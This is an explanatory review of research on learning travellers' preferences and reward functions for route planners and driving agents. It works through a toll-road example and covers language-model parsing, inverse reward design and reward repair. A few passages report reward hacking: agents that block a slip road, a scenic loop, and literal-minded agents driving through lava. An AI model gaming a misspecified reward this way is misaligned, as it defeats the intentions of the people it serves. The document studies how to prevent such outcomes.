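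In LLMAP, the language model extracts the kinds of places to visit, any deadline, any required order, and two weights that add up to one. The first weight is for the quality of the stops, measured by ratings and reviews, and the second for keeping the route short. The program gets candidate places from a map service and goes through the possible orders. It discards those that break a rule, then picks the route with the best weighted score.

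For the test, Yuan and colleagues drew weights at random and had GPT-4o write 1,000 requests that expressed them without numbers. They checked how well language models could recover the weights from the requests. The best models extracted the places almost perfectly, but even the best scored only 91 per cent on weight similarity.

The models' estimates varied little across true weights from 0 to 0.3, or across those from 0.7 to 1, and were around 0.5 for true weights from 0.4 to 0.6. The estimates distinguished weak preferences from strong ones, but not how strong each preference was. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who is "in a hurry", which could mean a weight on distance anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

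That range is wider than it looks, because a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 is a ratio of 2.3, while 0.9 against 0.1 is a ratio of 9. If the two weights were for dollars and minutes, *a* would lie between 2.3 and 9, and a $6 toll would count as anything from 14 to 54 minutes. Every value in that range gives the same route for each trip in the running example, but if the toll saved half an hour, the route would depend on the exact value. At a weight of 1, *a* is infinite, so a planner that used 1 instead of 0.7 would treat a moderate dislike of tolls as a refusal ever to pay one.

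The system in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents*, whose scenic route also cost much more in tolls, uses a coarser scale. One language-model agent sorts the request into places, rules and preferences, and others handle each part. The system treats "avoid toll roads" as a rule that the route may not break. It scores vaguer wishes such as "scenic" as 0 if the user did not mention them, 0.5 if compromise is acceptable, and 1 if they are strong requirements. The system then searches for routes on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one feature without getting worse on another, and a final agent explains the trade-offs between them.

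Halving the scenic cost of every road doesn't change which routes are on that front, so the difference between 0.5 and 1 can matter only when the system selects a few of those routes to show or treats the 1 as a rule.

GPT-4o wrote the 100 test requests and the researchers edited them. The parser identified rules perfectly but scored 0.79 out of 1 for preferences on a measure that penalises both missed and invented ones. Simply prompting the model scored 0.74. The route tests used an artificial map and a neighbourhood of New York, and involved no travellers. When the researchers changed the request to ask for more safety, the route stayed the same. They say the original route was already the safest, but its danger score was 7.54, and the shortest route they tested later scored 7.41, which is safer.

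### Requests from real travellers

*ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026) did involve real people, although it plans public transport journeys in London, not car journeys. A language model reads the request and scores the importance of accessibility, crowding, safety and sightseeing from 0 to 1, guided by the five most similar requests from a library of scored examples. The program drops every score below 0.6 and keeps at most the two highest. A timetable search then finds the Pareto front for travel time, number of changes and the chosen criteria, and the user picks from all the routes on it.

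The limit of two is meant to save time. A search with two extra criteria took 50 seconds on average, and one with three took almost nine minutes. With all four, the program ran out of memory on medium and long journeys. A traveller who cares about three things would have to mention the third in a follow-up message.

Twelve participants each wrote ten requests before learning which four criteria the system used, then scored how important each criterion was in their own requests. The best version of the model differed from their scores by 0.098 on average, compared with about 0.41 for the same kind of model without training or examples. The best version chose exactly the right criteria for 67.5 per cent of requests, so about one search in three would start with the wrong criteria.

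Much of the benefit came from wishes people only implied. Yang and colleagues compared the model with a list of keywords on the simpler task of marking each criterion as important or not. Keyword matching marked all four criteria correctly for 24 per cent of requests, and the model did so for 72.5 per cent. Someone who mentions travelling with a grandmother, for example, may care about safety without using any word on the list.

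### Language models as reward writers

Another approach has the language model write the reward function as code, then trains an agent with it. Code can express preferences that no weighted sum of route features can, including some that depend on what happened earlier.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, divide a long task into subtasks and ask for two rewards, one for the choice of the next subtask, which can depend on the previous one, and one for how the agent carries out a subtask. For the toll trip with two legs, each leg could be a subtask with a toll version and a free version. The first reward could then express "at most one toll" by penalising the toll version only after another toll. With three legs, an agent that remembers only the previous leg could pay a toll, drive free and pay again without penalty, unless the state also included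 a count of tolls.

GPT-4o receives a task description, parts of the simulator's code, the available actions and subtasks, and a written specification of the desired behaviour. It writes eight candidate rewards for carrying out subtasks. The program removes those with coding errors, trains an agent on each of the rest and keeps the agents that can do the subtasks. It then repeats the process for the rewards that govern the choice of subtask. The researchers ran this three times for each setting and compared the results with those of a "flat" version, in which GPT-4o wrote a single reward based on the current state and action.

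The settings were a rescue mission, moving food around a simulated kitchen, and making a salad. Counting only rewards whose agents completed the task, the share that followed the whole specification as well as possible was:

| Setting | Two-level reward, per cent | Flat reward, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 69 | 12.5 |
| Moving food | 62.5 | 0 |
| Salad | 93 | 10 |

In the first two settings, a flat reward cannot express part of the specification because it has no record of the previous subtask. GPT-4o often filled this gap with variables that did not exist. The salad result is more informative about language models, because a flat reward could have worked there but only one candidate was correct.

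Thirty people recruited online also watched videos of agents from the rescue and salad settings and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the specification. The two-level agents averaged 4.64 for the rescue and 4.47 for the salad, compared with 3.46 and 1.70 for the flat agents. Raters judged the agents against a text they had been given, so a high rating doesn't mean they would have wanted that behaviour themselves.

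### Language models as judges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method called EARS that combines verbal descriptions with comparisons. Two copies of a language model first role-play a structured discussion between a person with a stake in the task and a facilitator. This discussion produces a short list of features that the agent can observe, code to measure each one, and a guess at its likely range.

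The program then invents trips by drawing a value for each feature from its range, without using a map or a simulator. For example, it might pair a trip that costs $6 and takes 30 minutes with a free one that takes 42 minutes. The two trips differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare, and the program picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the sets of weights that still fit the earlier answers. Unlike CRED, it doesn't need the trips to be drivable on any road, and many may be physically impossible.

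A person could judge the pairs, but in the experiments either a known reward function or a language model given a written specification of the goals judged them. The tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to people with diabetes, and controlling a car on a highway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success on 500 simulated runs, using the agreement score from Muslimani and colleagues' study. They report that EARS came closer to the known reward than asking a language model to write the whole reward at once.

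More surprisingly, they found that with direct writing, even an extremely detailed description of the correct reward often gave a result no better aligned than no description at all. This suggests that vague requests aren't the only cause of bad rewards. A traveller could explain her trade-offs at length and still get the wrong numbers, which is a reason to check them against a few specific pairs of routes.

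### "Avoid tolls if you can"

Someone who asks the planner to avoid tolls "if you can" has told it which way her preference goes, but not how much time a toll has to save before she would pay it, whether she objects to the price or to the booth, or who is paying. The phrase "if you can" is also unclear, because it could mean Waze's strict rule or Google's looser one.

Every system still needs an exchange rate, and her sentence doesn't give one. LLMAP takes it from what its language model has learned about what people generally mean by such words. In ChatPlanner, much of it comes from the researchers. Guided by earlier research, they assigned scores to eight types of traveller and five situations, then trained the model on requests with those scores. They gave a sightseeing tourist 0.9 for sightseeing and a daily commuter 0.2, so a commuter who loves the river would have to mention it.

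The model also produces scores when the traveller expresses no preference. For 30 requests that contained only a start, a destination and a time, ChatPlanner's scores averaged around 0.5, so Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.6. A program that put those scores directly into a weighted sum would send people on detours past monuments even if they hadn't mentioned sightseeing.

Scoring tolls and travel time from 0 to 1 doesn't establish how much extra time a traveller would accept to save a dollar. In the hierarchical-agent study, tolls, distance and scenery on the artificial map are all on scales from 0 to 1. Suppose a designer did the same on a real map, with equal weights, and set the top of each scale at the highest toll, $6, and the longest travel time, 60 minutes. A dollar of toll would then count as much as 10 minutes of travel. Adding one $30 bridge anywhere on the map would reduce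 that to 2 minutes, even though the traveller's request had not changed.

A language-model judge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the traveller specifies only "avoid tolls if you can", and the judge has to choose between a 30-minute route with a $6 toll and a free route that takes 42 minutes. The text doesn't determine which is better, so the judge will choose on some other basis, perhaps what most people would do. After a hundred such pairs the program will have a very precise value of *a*, but it will reflect the judge's trade-off between time and money rather than the traveller's. Newer models may estimate typical preferences better than the 2024 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, but they still can't determine this traveller's trade-off from a text that leaves it out.

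Two of the systems partly avoid the need for an exact rate by showing several routes and letting the traveller choose. This works best with a short list, and she has to look at a screen before she sets off.

### Satisfaction or agreement with a target?

Most of these studies measure how closely a program reproduces an answer that the researchers already had.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Measure of success | People in the test |
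|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | Simulated users | Return under each user's true weights | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Random weights, put into words by GPT-4o | Recovery of the weights; route quality | None |
| *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* | Requests written by GPT-4o | Match with an annotated answer; route costs | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Participants' own requests | Match with their scores; choice of route | 12 |
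| Qian and colleagues | Written specifications | Known reward; ratings against the text | 30 |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Known reward or language-model judge | Agreement with the known reward | None |

A program can match the target in a test and still get a real traveller's preferences wrong. If GPT-4o expresses a weight of 0.7 as "I'd rather avoid tolls" and another model turns the sentence back into 0.7, this counts as a success in the test, but a real person who typed the same words could have a weight of 0.95. Measuring agreement with the target is still useful because it can catch basic errors, such as a parser missing the word "scenic".

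Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring satisfaction. For 78 journeys, they combined ChatPlanner's routes with those from a planner that considered only travel time and changes, and asked participants to mark their favourites. In 68 per cent of cases, the favourite was a route that only ChatPlanner had found. In the rest, the simpler planner had also found a favourite.

The 68 per cent could reflect ChatPlanner's longer lists of routes rather than a better understanding of what people wanted. In a separate test on 30 journeys, ChatPlanner found 17 routes on average and the simpler planner fewer than two. With lists of those lengths, a person choosing at random would pick a ChatPlanner-only route more than three-quarters of the time, though this comparison is rough because the journeys were different. The crowding and safety levels were also simulated, so a participant who picked a "quiet"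 route could not be sure it was quiet. A fairer test would offer equally long lists from both planners, use real conditions, and ask people again after they had made the trip.

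## What can a designer do when the right reward is unknown?

Even after comparisons and typed requests, a program may have only rough estimates of *a* and *b* when the traveller needs a route. The designer can let her make the final choice, train an agent that works for many different weights, or have the program represent its uncertainty and account for it when planning.

### A road that no weight selects

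Add a fourth road to the first trip, a bridge road that takes 38 minutes and has a $3 toll.

| Road | Minutes | Toll | Return at *a* = 1 | Return at *a* = 2 | Return at *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll motorway | 30 | $6 | −36 | −42 | −48 |
| Bridge road | 38 | $3 | −41 | −44 | −47 |
| Main road | 42 | $0 | −42 | −42 | −42 |

The bridge road never comes first, even though no other road is better on both time and money. It beats the motorway only if 38 + 3*a* is less than 30 + 6*a*, which requires *a* to be above 2.67. It beats the main road only if 38 + 3*a* is less than 42, which requires *a* to be below 1.33. No value of *a* meets both conditions, and changing *b* doesn't help because none of these roads is scenic.

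A traveller who alternated between the motorway and the main road would average 36 minutes and $3 a trip, two minutes quicker than the bridge road for the same money. The return of that mixture is halfway between the returns of the two roads, whatever *a* is, so one of them does at least as well as the mixture and therefore better than the bridge road.

On a single trip, though, she can't drive the average. The bridge road is the right choice if she has only $4 in cash, or if a $6 toll bothers her far more than twice as much as a $3 one. A designer could express the second case with a penalty of 0.4 minutes times the square of the toll in dollars. The totals are then 44.4 for the motorway, 41.6 for the bridge road and 42 for the main road. But the designer now has to choose the shape of a curve as well as a number. On a route with several toll booths, the penalty at each one also depends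 on what the driver has already paid, so the state needs memory again.

### Letting the traveller pick

The motorway, the bridge road and the main road form the Pareto front for time and money. The coast road is not on it, because the main road is also free and takes 13 minutes less. If scenery counts as a third feature, the coast road joins the front.

A planner can find the front for time and money by finding the fastest road within a toll limit, then repeating the search with higher limits. A limit of $0 gives the main road, $3 gives the bridge road and $6 gives the motorway. Trying every value of *a* from zero upwards would find only the motorway and the main road. The planner can then show the traveller the whole front, and she can choose a road without anyone writing down her exchange rate.

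Google took a step towards this in March 2026, when Daniel (2026) announced in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* that Google Maps would tell drivers about the trade-offs of alternative routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. The change began in the United States. Showing trade-offs suits tolls well, because a driver who has never thought about *a* can still decide whether this toll is worth paying today. The announcement doesn't include a test of whether drivers end up happier with their routes or explain how Maps selects the alternatives.

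That selection matters because a full front is often too long to read. ChatPlanner, the London public transport planner, found 17 routes on average in one of its tests, which is more than most people want to compare before setting off. But the designer has to use judgement again to shorten the list. A program that plans with many different weights and shows the winners will never show the bridge road. One that hides one of any two routes within five minutes of each other will drop either the bridge road or the main road, even though they differ by $3.

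The front also covers only the features that the program measures. Suppose another free road takes 43 minutes and has no sharp bends, while the main road takes 42 minutes and has four. A planner that measures only time and money discards the straighter road because it is a minute slower and no cheaper. But the driver with the carsick passenger counts each sharp bend as an extra half minute, which makes the main road equivalent to 44 minutes, so this driver would have preferred the straighter road.

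### One agent for many weights

A planner with a map can offer the traveller a slider for *a* and search again whenever she moves it. This is harder for a learning agent, because its policy comes from long training on one reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning addresses this by giving the agent a separate reward for each objective at every step and training a policy that takes the weights as input along with the state. An agent trained this way on the three original roads could take the motorway when the traveller sets *a* = 1 and the main road when she sets *a* = 3, with no further training.

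Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to driving style. Their simulated car receives a camera image in which software has labelled the objects, along with its own speed and controls, the speed limit and the next point on its route. A fixed core reward covers progress, lane keeping and collisions. The user sets the weights on four other objectives:

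- aggressiveness, which rewards hard acceleration and sharp turning
- comfort, which penalises sudden changes in speed, steering and throttle
- speed, which rewards driving close to a target based on the speed limit
- efficiency, which rewards a light throttle and gentle acceleration at a reasonable speed

Each training drive began with a random set of weights. The program also reused stored experience with other weights, so the agent could learn about many weightings from one drive.

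The researchers trained ten agents and tested each with 540 sets of weights on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres. In a separate analysis, the weights mostly had the intended effects. Raising the weight on speed made the car faster, raising the weight on comfort made it slower and smoother, and raising the weight on aggressiveness increased acceleration and jerkiness. On one right turn, the car reached a peak speed of about 15 km/h with all the weight on speed and an average speed of about 7 km/h with all of it on comfort.

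The agents drove poorly, completing 57 per cent of a route on average and getting an average driving score of 42 per cent, which is route completion reduced for collisions, speeding and other faults. The routes were under a kilometre long and in the same four simulated towns the agents had trained in, so the paper is generous in describing this performance as robust. The simulation also ignored traffic lights, and no passengers judged the results. The study therefore shows that one policy can respond to changing weights, but not that people would be satisfied with the response.

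The user's four weights are also a small share of the numbers that determine the behaviour. The researchers had fixed 19 values in the core reward and ten more inside the style objectives, including how much a change in steering counts against comfort compared with a change in speed. If a passenger minds the steering but the designer thought mainly of the braking, moving the comfort slider won't correct the balance between the two. A slider for *a* also can't select the bridge road if the agent maximises a weighted sum.

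Users may also find it hard to set the sliders. Dance and Choi (2020), at NAVER LABS Europe, trained one adaptable policy for a robot that carries drinks round a café. It had seven settings, including top speeds, accelerations and the penalty for an emergency stop. To choose them, the researchers asked five people 20 questions each about which of two drives suited the café better. The same five people later preferred the chosen settings to random ones in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. Random settings are easy to beat, even though an expert had picked the range they came from. A more useful result for designers is that the adaptable policy earned about as much reward as policies trained for a single setting.

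### The written reward as evidence

A designer can also have the program treat the written reward as a clue to the right one, which, unlike the two approaches so far, requires nothing of the traveller. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what the designer wants in others.

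Write *w* for a possible list of true weights, *w̃* for the list the designer wrote, and *M* for the map she had in mind. The probability of *w* is then

*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × e^(β × *w* · φ̃) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before anyone saw the written reward. φ̃ is the list of average features (minutes, tolls and so on) of the trips that the written reward produces on *M*, so *w* · φ̃ is how good those trips are if *w* is true. β measures the designer's skill. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives. ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one.

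For example, suppose the designer has only the first trip in mind, with the three original roads and *b* = 0, and can write either *a* = 1 or *a* = 3. She writes 3, which leads to the main road, while 1 would have led to the motorway. With β = 0.2 and equal starting odds, the calculation is the same as for the earlier driver who chose the main road over the motorway, and the probability that *a* = 3 is again 77 per cent.

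The two results match because the evidence from a written reward depends only on the behaviour it produces on the designer's map. If 15 had also been on her list, writing 15 would have given the same evidence as writing 3, because both result in taking the main road.

### A designer who never thought of ferries

None of the designer's trips involved a ferry, so her reward has no term for one. Later, the planner is used on a map where a free route with a ferry crossing reaches the town in 35 minutes. A planner that maximizes the reward as written scores this route −35 and the main road −42, so it chooses the ferry route.

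Inverse reward design adds a ferry weight to the list *w*. No road on the designer's map had a ferry, so the ferry entry in φ̃ is zero for every reward she could have written. The ferry weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z*(*w*), and its probabilities do not change, even though the estimate for tolls has narrowed.

Suppose that, under this wide estimate, the driver is equally likely to find a crossing as bad as 20 extra minutes, not to care, or to enjoy it enough to make up for 5 minutes. The ferry route is then worth −55, −35 or −30, which averages −40. A planner that maximises the average still takes the ferry, so keeping track of the uncertainty has not changed the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst case, where the ferry route is worth −55, so their planner takes the main road.

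*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar example in which an agent is unsure about the reward of one tile on a grid. The agent's average estimate is 8.0 for the path across the tile and 5.2 for the path round it, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for the uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round.

Worst-case planning, unlike average planning, can choose a different route just because a feature is recorded differently. Suppose the designer's software records "ferry avoided" instead of "ferry taken". The main road now carries the uncertain feature, with a value of +20, 0 or −5, and its worst case is −47. The ferry route stays at −35, so the cautious planner takes the ferry, although the driver's possible preferences haven't changed. To avoid this problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure features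 relative to a reference point. In their preliminary tests, the average features from the designer's own map worked best as the reference. A trip without a ferry then counts as normal, and the planner avoids the ferry whichever way the software records it.

The main experiment used a small grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The reward came from maps without lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps. Agents that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while agents that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning mostly avoided it. The cautious agents also mostly avoided it in a harder version with no explicit lava feature, where agents had only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted those measurements into dirt, grass and target. The literal agents suffered because the classifier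 could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design suffered because the trips it learned from had been planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to find weights on the raw measurements that matched those trips.

The researchers in that experiment chose the rewards or drew them at random instead of having people write them, and they assumed that a designer's errors follow the formula. The method also depends on the program considering the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises. For example, it would never choose the ferry for a driver who loves boats.

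### A separate reward for each map

If a reward is evidence about one map, a designer can write a separate reward for each map and let the program combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) proposed this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* to save work. The first trip needs only an *a* above 2 and the second only an *a* below 10, so a designer could write 20 for the first and 1 for the second, and each would work on its own trip. The program multiplies the evidence from the two trips and gives more weight to values between 2 and 10, which suit both.

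The researchers tested the idea with people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants adjusted sliders to set a reward for five small grid maps, and in another, 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Every participant tried both writing one reward for all the environments and writing a separate reward for each. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time, and the combined result lost 69.8 per cent less return in new environments. Participants also found writing separate rewards much easier.

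These are large effects. In the follow-up studies, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every map contained all five, writing a separate reward for each map worked about as well as writing one joint reward, because each separate reward was then as hard to write as the joint one. The time saved was also no longer significant with three, seven or nine maps. For travel preferences, a designer might therefore write one reward for a trip with tolls and no coast, and another for a trip with a coast and no tolls.

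The participants had an advantage over a traveller because the screen showed them the path they were supposed to produce. They had to find numbers that produced it, without having to decide whether 20 kilometres of coast is worth 13 minutes.

### Repairing the reward afterwards

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well on the maps the designer considered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* drops that assumption. It keeps the written reward and adds a correction at each step, which a neural network learns from a person's comparisons of trips. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward, and the person compares the agent's trips with trips from another policy, such as an older system. The correction stays close to zero where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the program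 tries to lower the worse trip's score before raising the better one's.

That last choice fits most known cases of reward hacking, in which the reward scores something bad too highly, as with the scenic loop. It fits the driver with *a* = 15 less well, because her reward undervalues the toll road and the method would begin by lowering the reward for the free one. The program relaxes this tendency over the rounds, and the paper reports that repair still worked better than the alternatives when the written reward was too harsh.

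The tests included the merging traffic example, in which agents had learned to block the slip road. Repairing a reward took fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch in most settings, but in the traffic setting its advantage over other methods was not statistically significant. A formula based on the true reward answered all the comparisons, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works with a person who is tired or undecided.

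### When is a question worth the interruption?

A cautious planner avoids the ferry because it can't tell whether the driver would mind taking it. It could ask her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be an important use of their method. But answering takes the driver's time and attention, so the planner needs a way to decide whether to ask.

In the first trip, if *b* = 0 and *a* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the planner's best expected reward without asking the driver is −42, from either the motorway (the average of −36 and −48) or the main road. If the driver told it *a*, the planner could take the motorway when *a* is 1, for −36, and the main road when *a* is 3, for −42, which averages −39. Learning *a* is therefore worth 3 minutes of driving, so the planner shouldn't ask if answering would bother the driver more than 3 extra minutes on the road.

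Knowing *a* is worth less if the planner is already fairly sure of it. When the probability of *a* = 3 is 90 per cent, it is worth only 0.6 minutes. A question is also worth less if the answer is unreliable. With the comparison model from earlier and a sensitivity of 0.2, asking whether she would pay $6 to save 12 minutes gets the right answer 77 per cent of the time and is worth 1.6 minutes. Asking whether she would pay $30 to save an hour is worth almost the full 3 minutes.

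One answer can apply to many trips. If she drives this route 200 times a year and her weights don't change, knowing *a* is worth 600 minutes, which justifies a fairly long conversation. But if her employer sometimes pays the toll, an answer from one day may be wrong the next.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had a program ask a designer to compare reward functions, choosing the most informative comparisons. They report that this did substantially better on new maps than inverse reward design without questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that the program can also ask for a single weight while holding the others fixed, which for a traveller would mean setting *a* with *b* already decided.

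In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, a program proposes a new map on which the rewards that still seem plausible lead to different behaviour, and the designer revises her reward to suit it. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward made the car crash. The study's 14 robotics experts wrote rewards that led to fewer driving faults when the program chose situations this way than when it proposed random or difficult-looking ones. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, so they may have been unusually patient with the program's proposals.

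These methods mostly choose questions by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights, and they ignore the time the person spends answering. That is reasonable when the person is an engineer at a desk, but for a driver waiting to leave, it would be better to weigh each question's expected benefit, measured in minutes, against the time it takes to answer.

### Limits instead of weights

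A designer who is unsure of the weights can still set some hard constraints. The rule "Spend at most $4 on tolls, then go as fast as possible" selects the bridge road, which no value of *a* can do. "Never board a ferry without asking" protects a seasick passenger even if nobody knows how much she would pay to avoid the crossing.

Constraints work best for limits that don't depend on the rest of the trip, such as the clearance a motorhome needs under a bridge. Dance and Choi capped their robot's speed directly by scaling its movements, because such limits are hard to enforce through a reward.

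A strict limit on a soft preference can rule out a much better option that is only slightly over it. On the second trip, the traveller with the $4 limit drives an extra hour to avoid going $2 over it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* gives two reasons for not building its list of driving faults into the reward as constraints. Breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver brakes hard at the sight of an accident. The list was also incomplete, since a car could follow too closely without breaking any rule on it. Constraints can rule out some of the worst trips while the planner is still unsure about the weights, but the planner needs those weights to choose among the remaining trips.

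### Someone still has to choose the features

An objection to all these methods is that they need a list of features, which is where the designer's ignorance does the most harm. A Pareto front for time and money leaves out the road without bends because bends aren't among its objectives. Users get a slider only for an objective that someone defined. The designer had forgotten ferries, and the cautious planner avoided the ferry only because its map marked them. It can't ask about a crossing that its data records as ordinary road.

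The objection is sound, but it is less of a problem for some methods than for others. The grid-world agents that avoided lava had no lava feature, only raw measurements in which lava looked unusual. A planner could similarly treat a road as doubtful if the road's data looks unlike anything on the designer's maps, but it would then also be cautious about many harmless roads.

A designer can also add a feature late without starting again. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes how the program recalculates what each reward she has already written implies once the new feature is included. Suppose she adds bends after writing rewards for ten maps. If one of those rewards sent the car down a road with 40 bends and she was content with the result, she is less likely to want a heavy penalty on bends. If none of the ten maps had a ferry, the same step would give no information about her preference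 on ferries.

Unlike the more elaborate methods, showing a driver several routes lets her act on things the program doesn't measure. If she can see on a screen that one of four roads winds, she can avoid it without anyone adding a feature for bends, as long as the list includes a straighter road.
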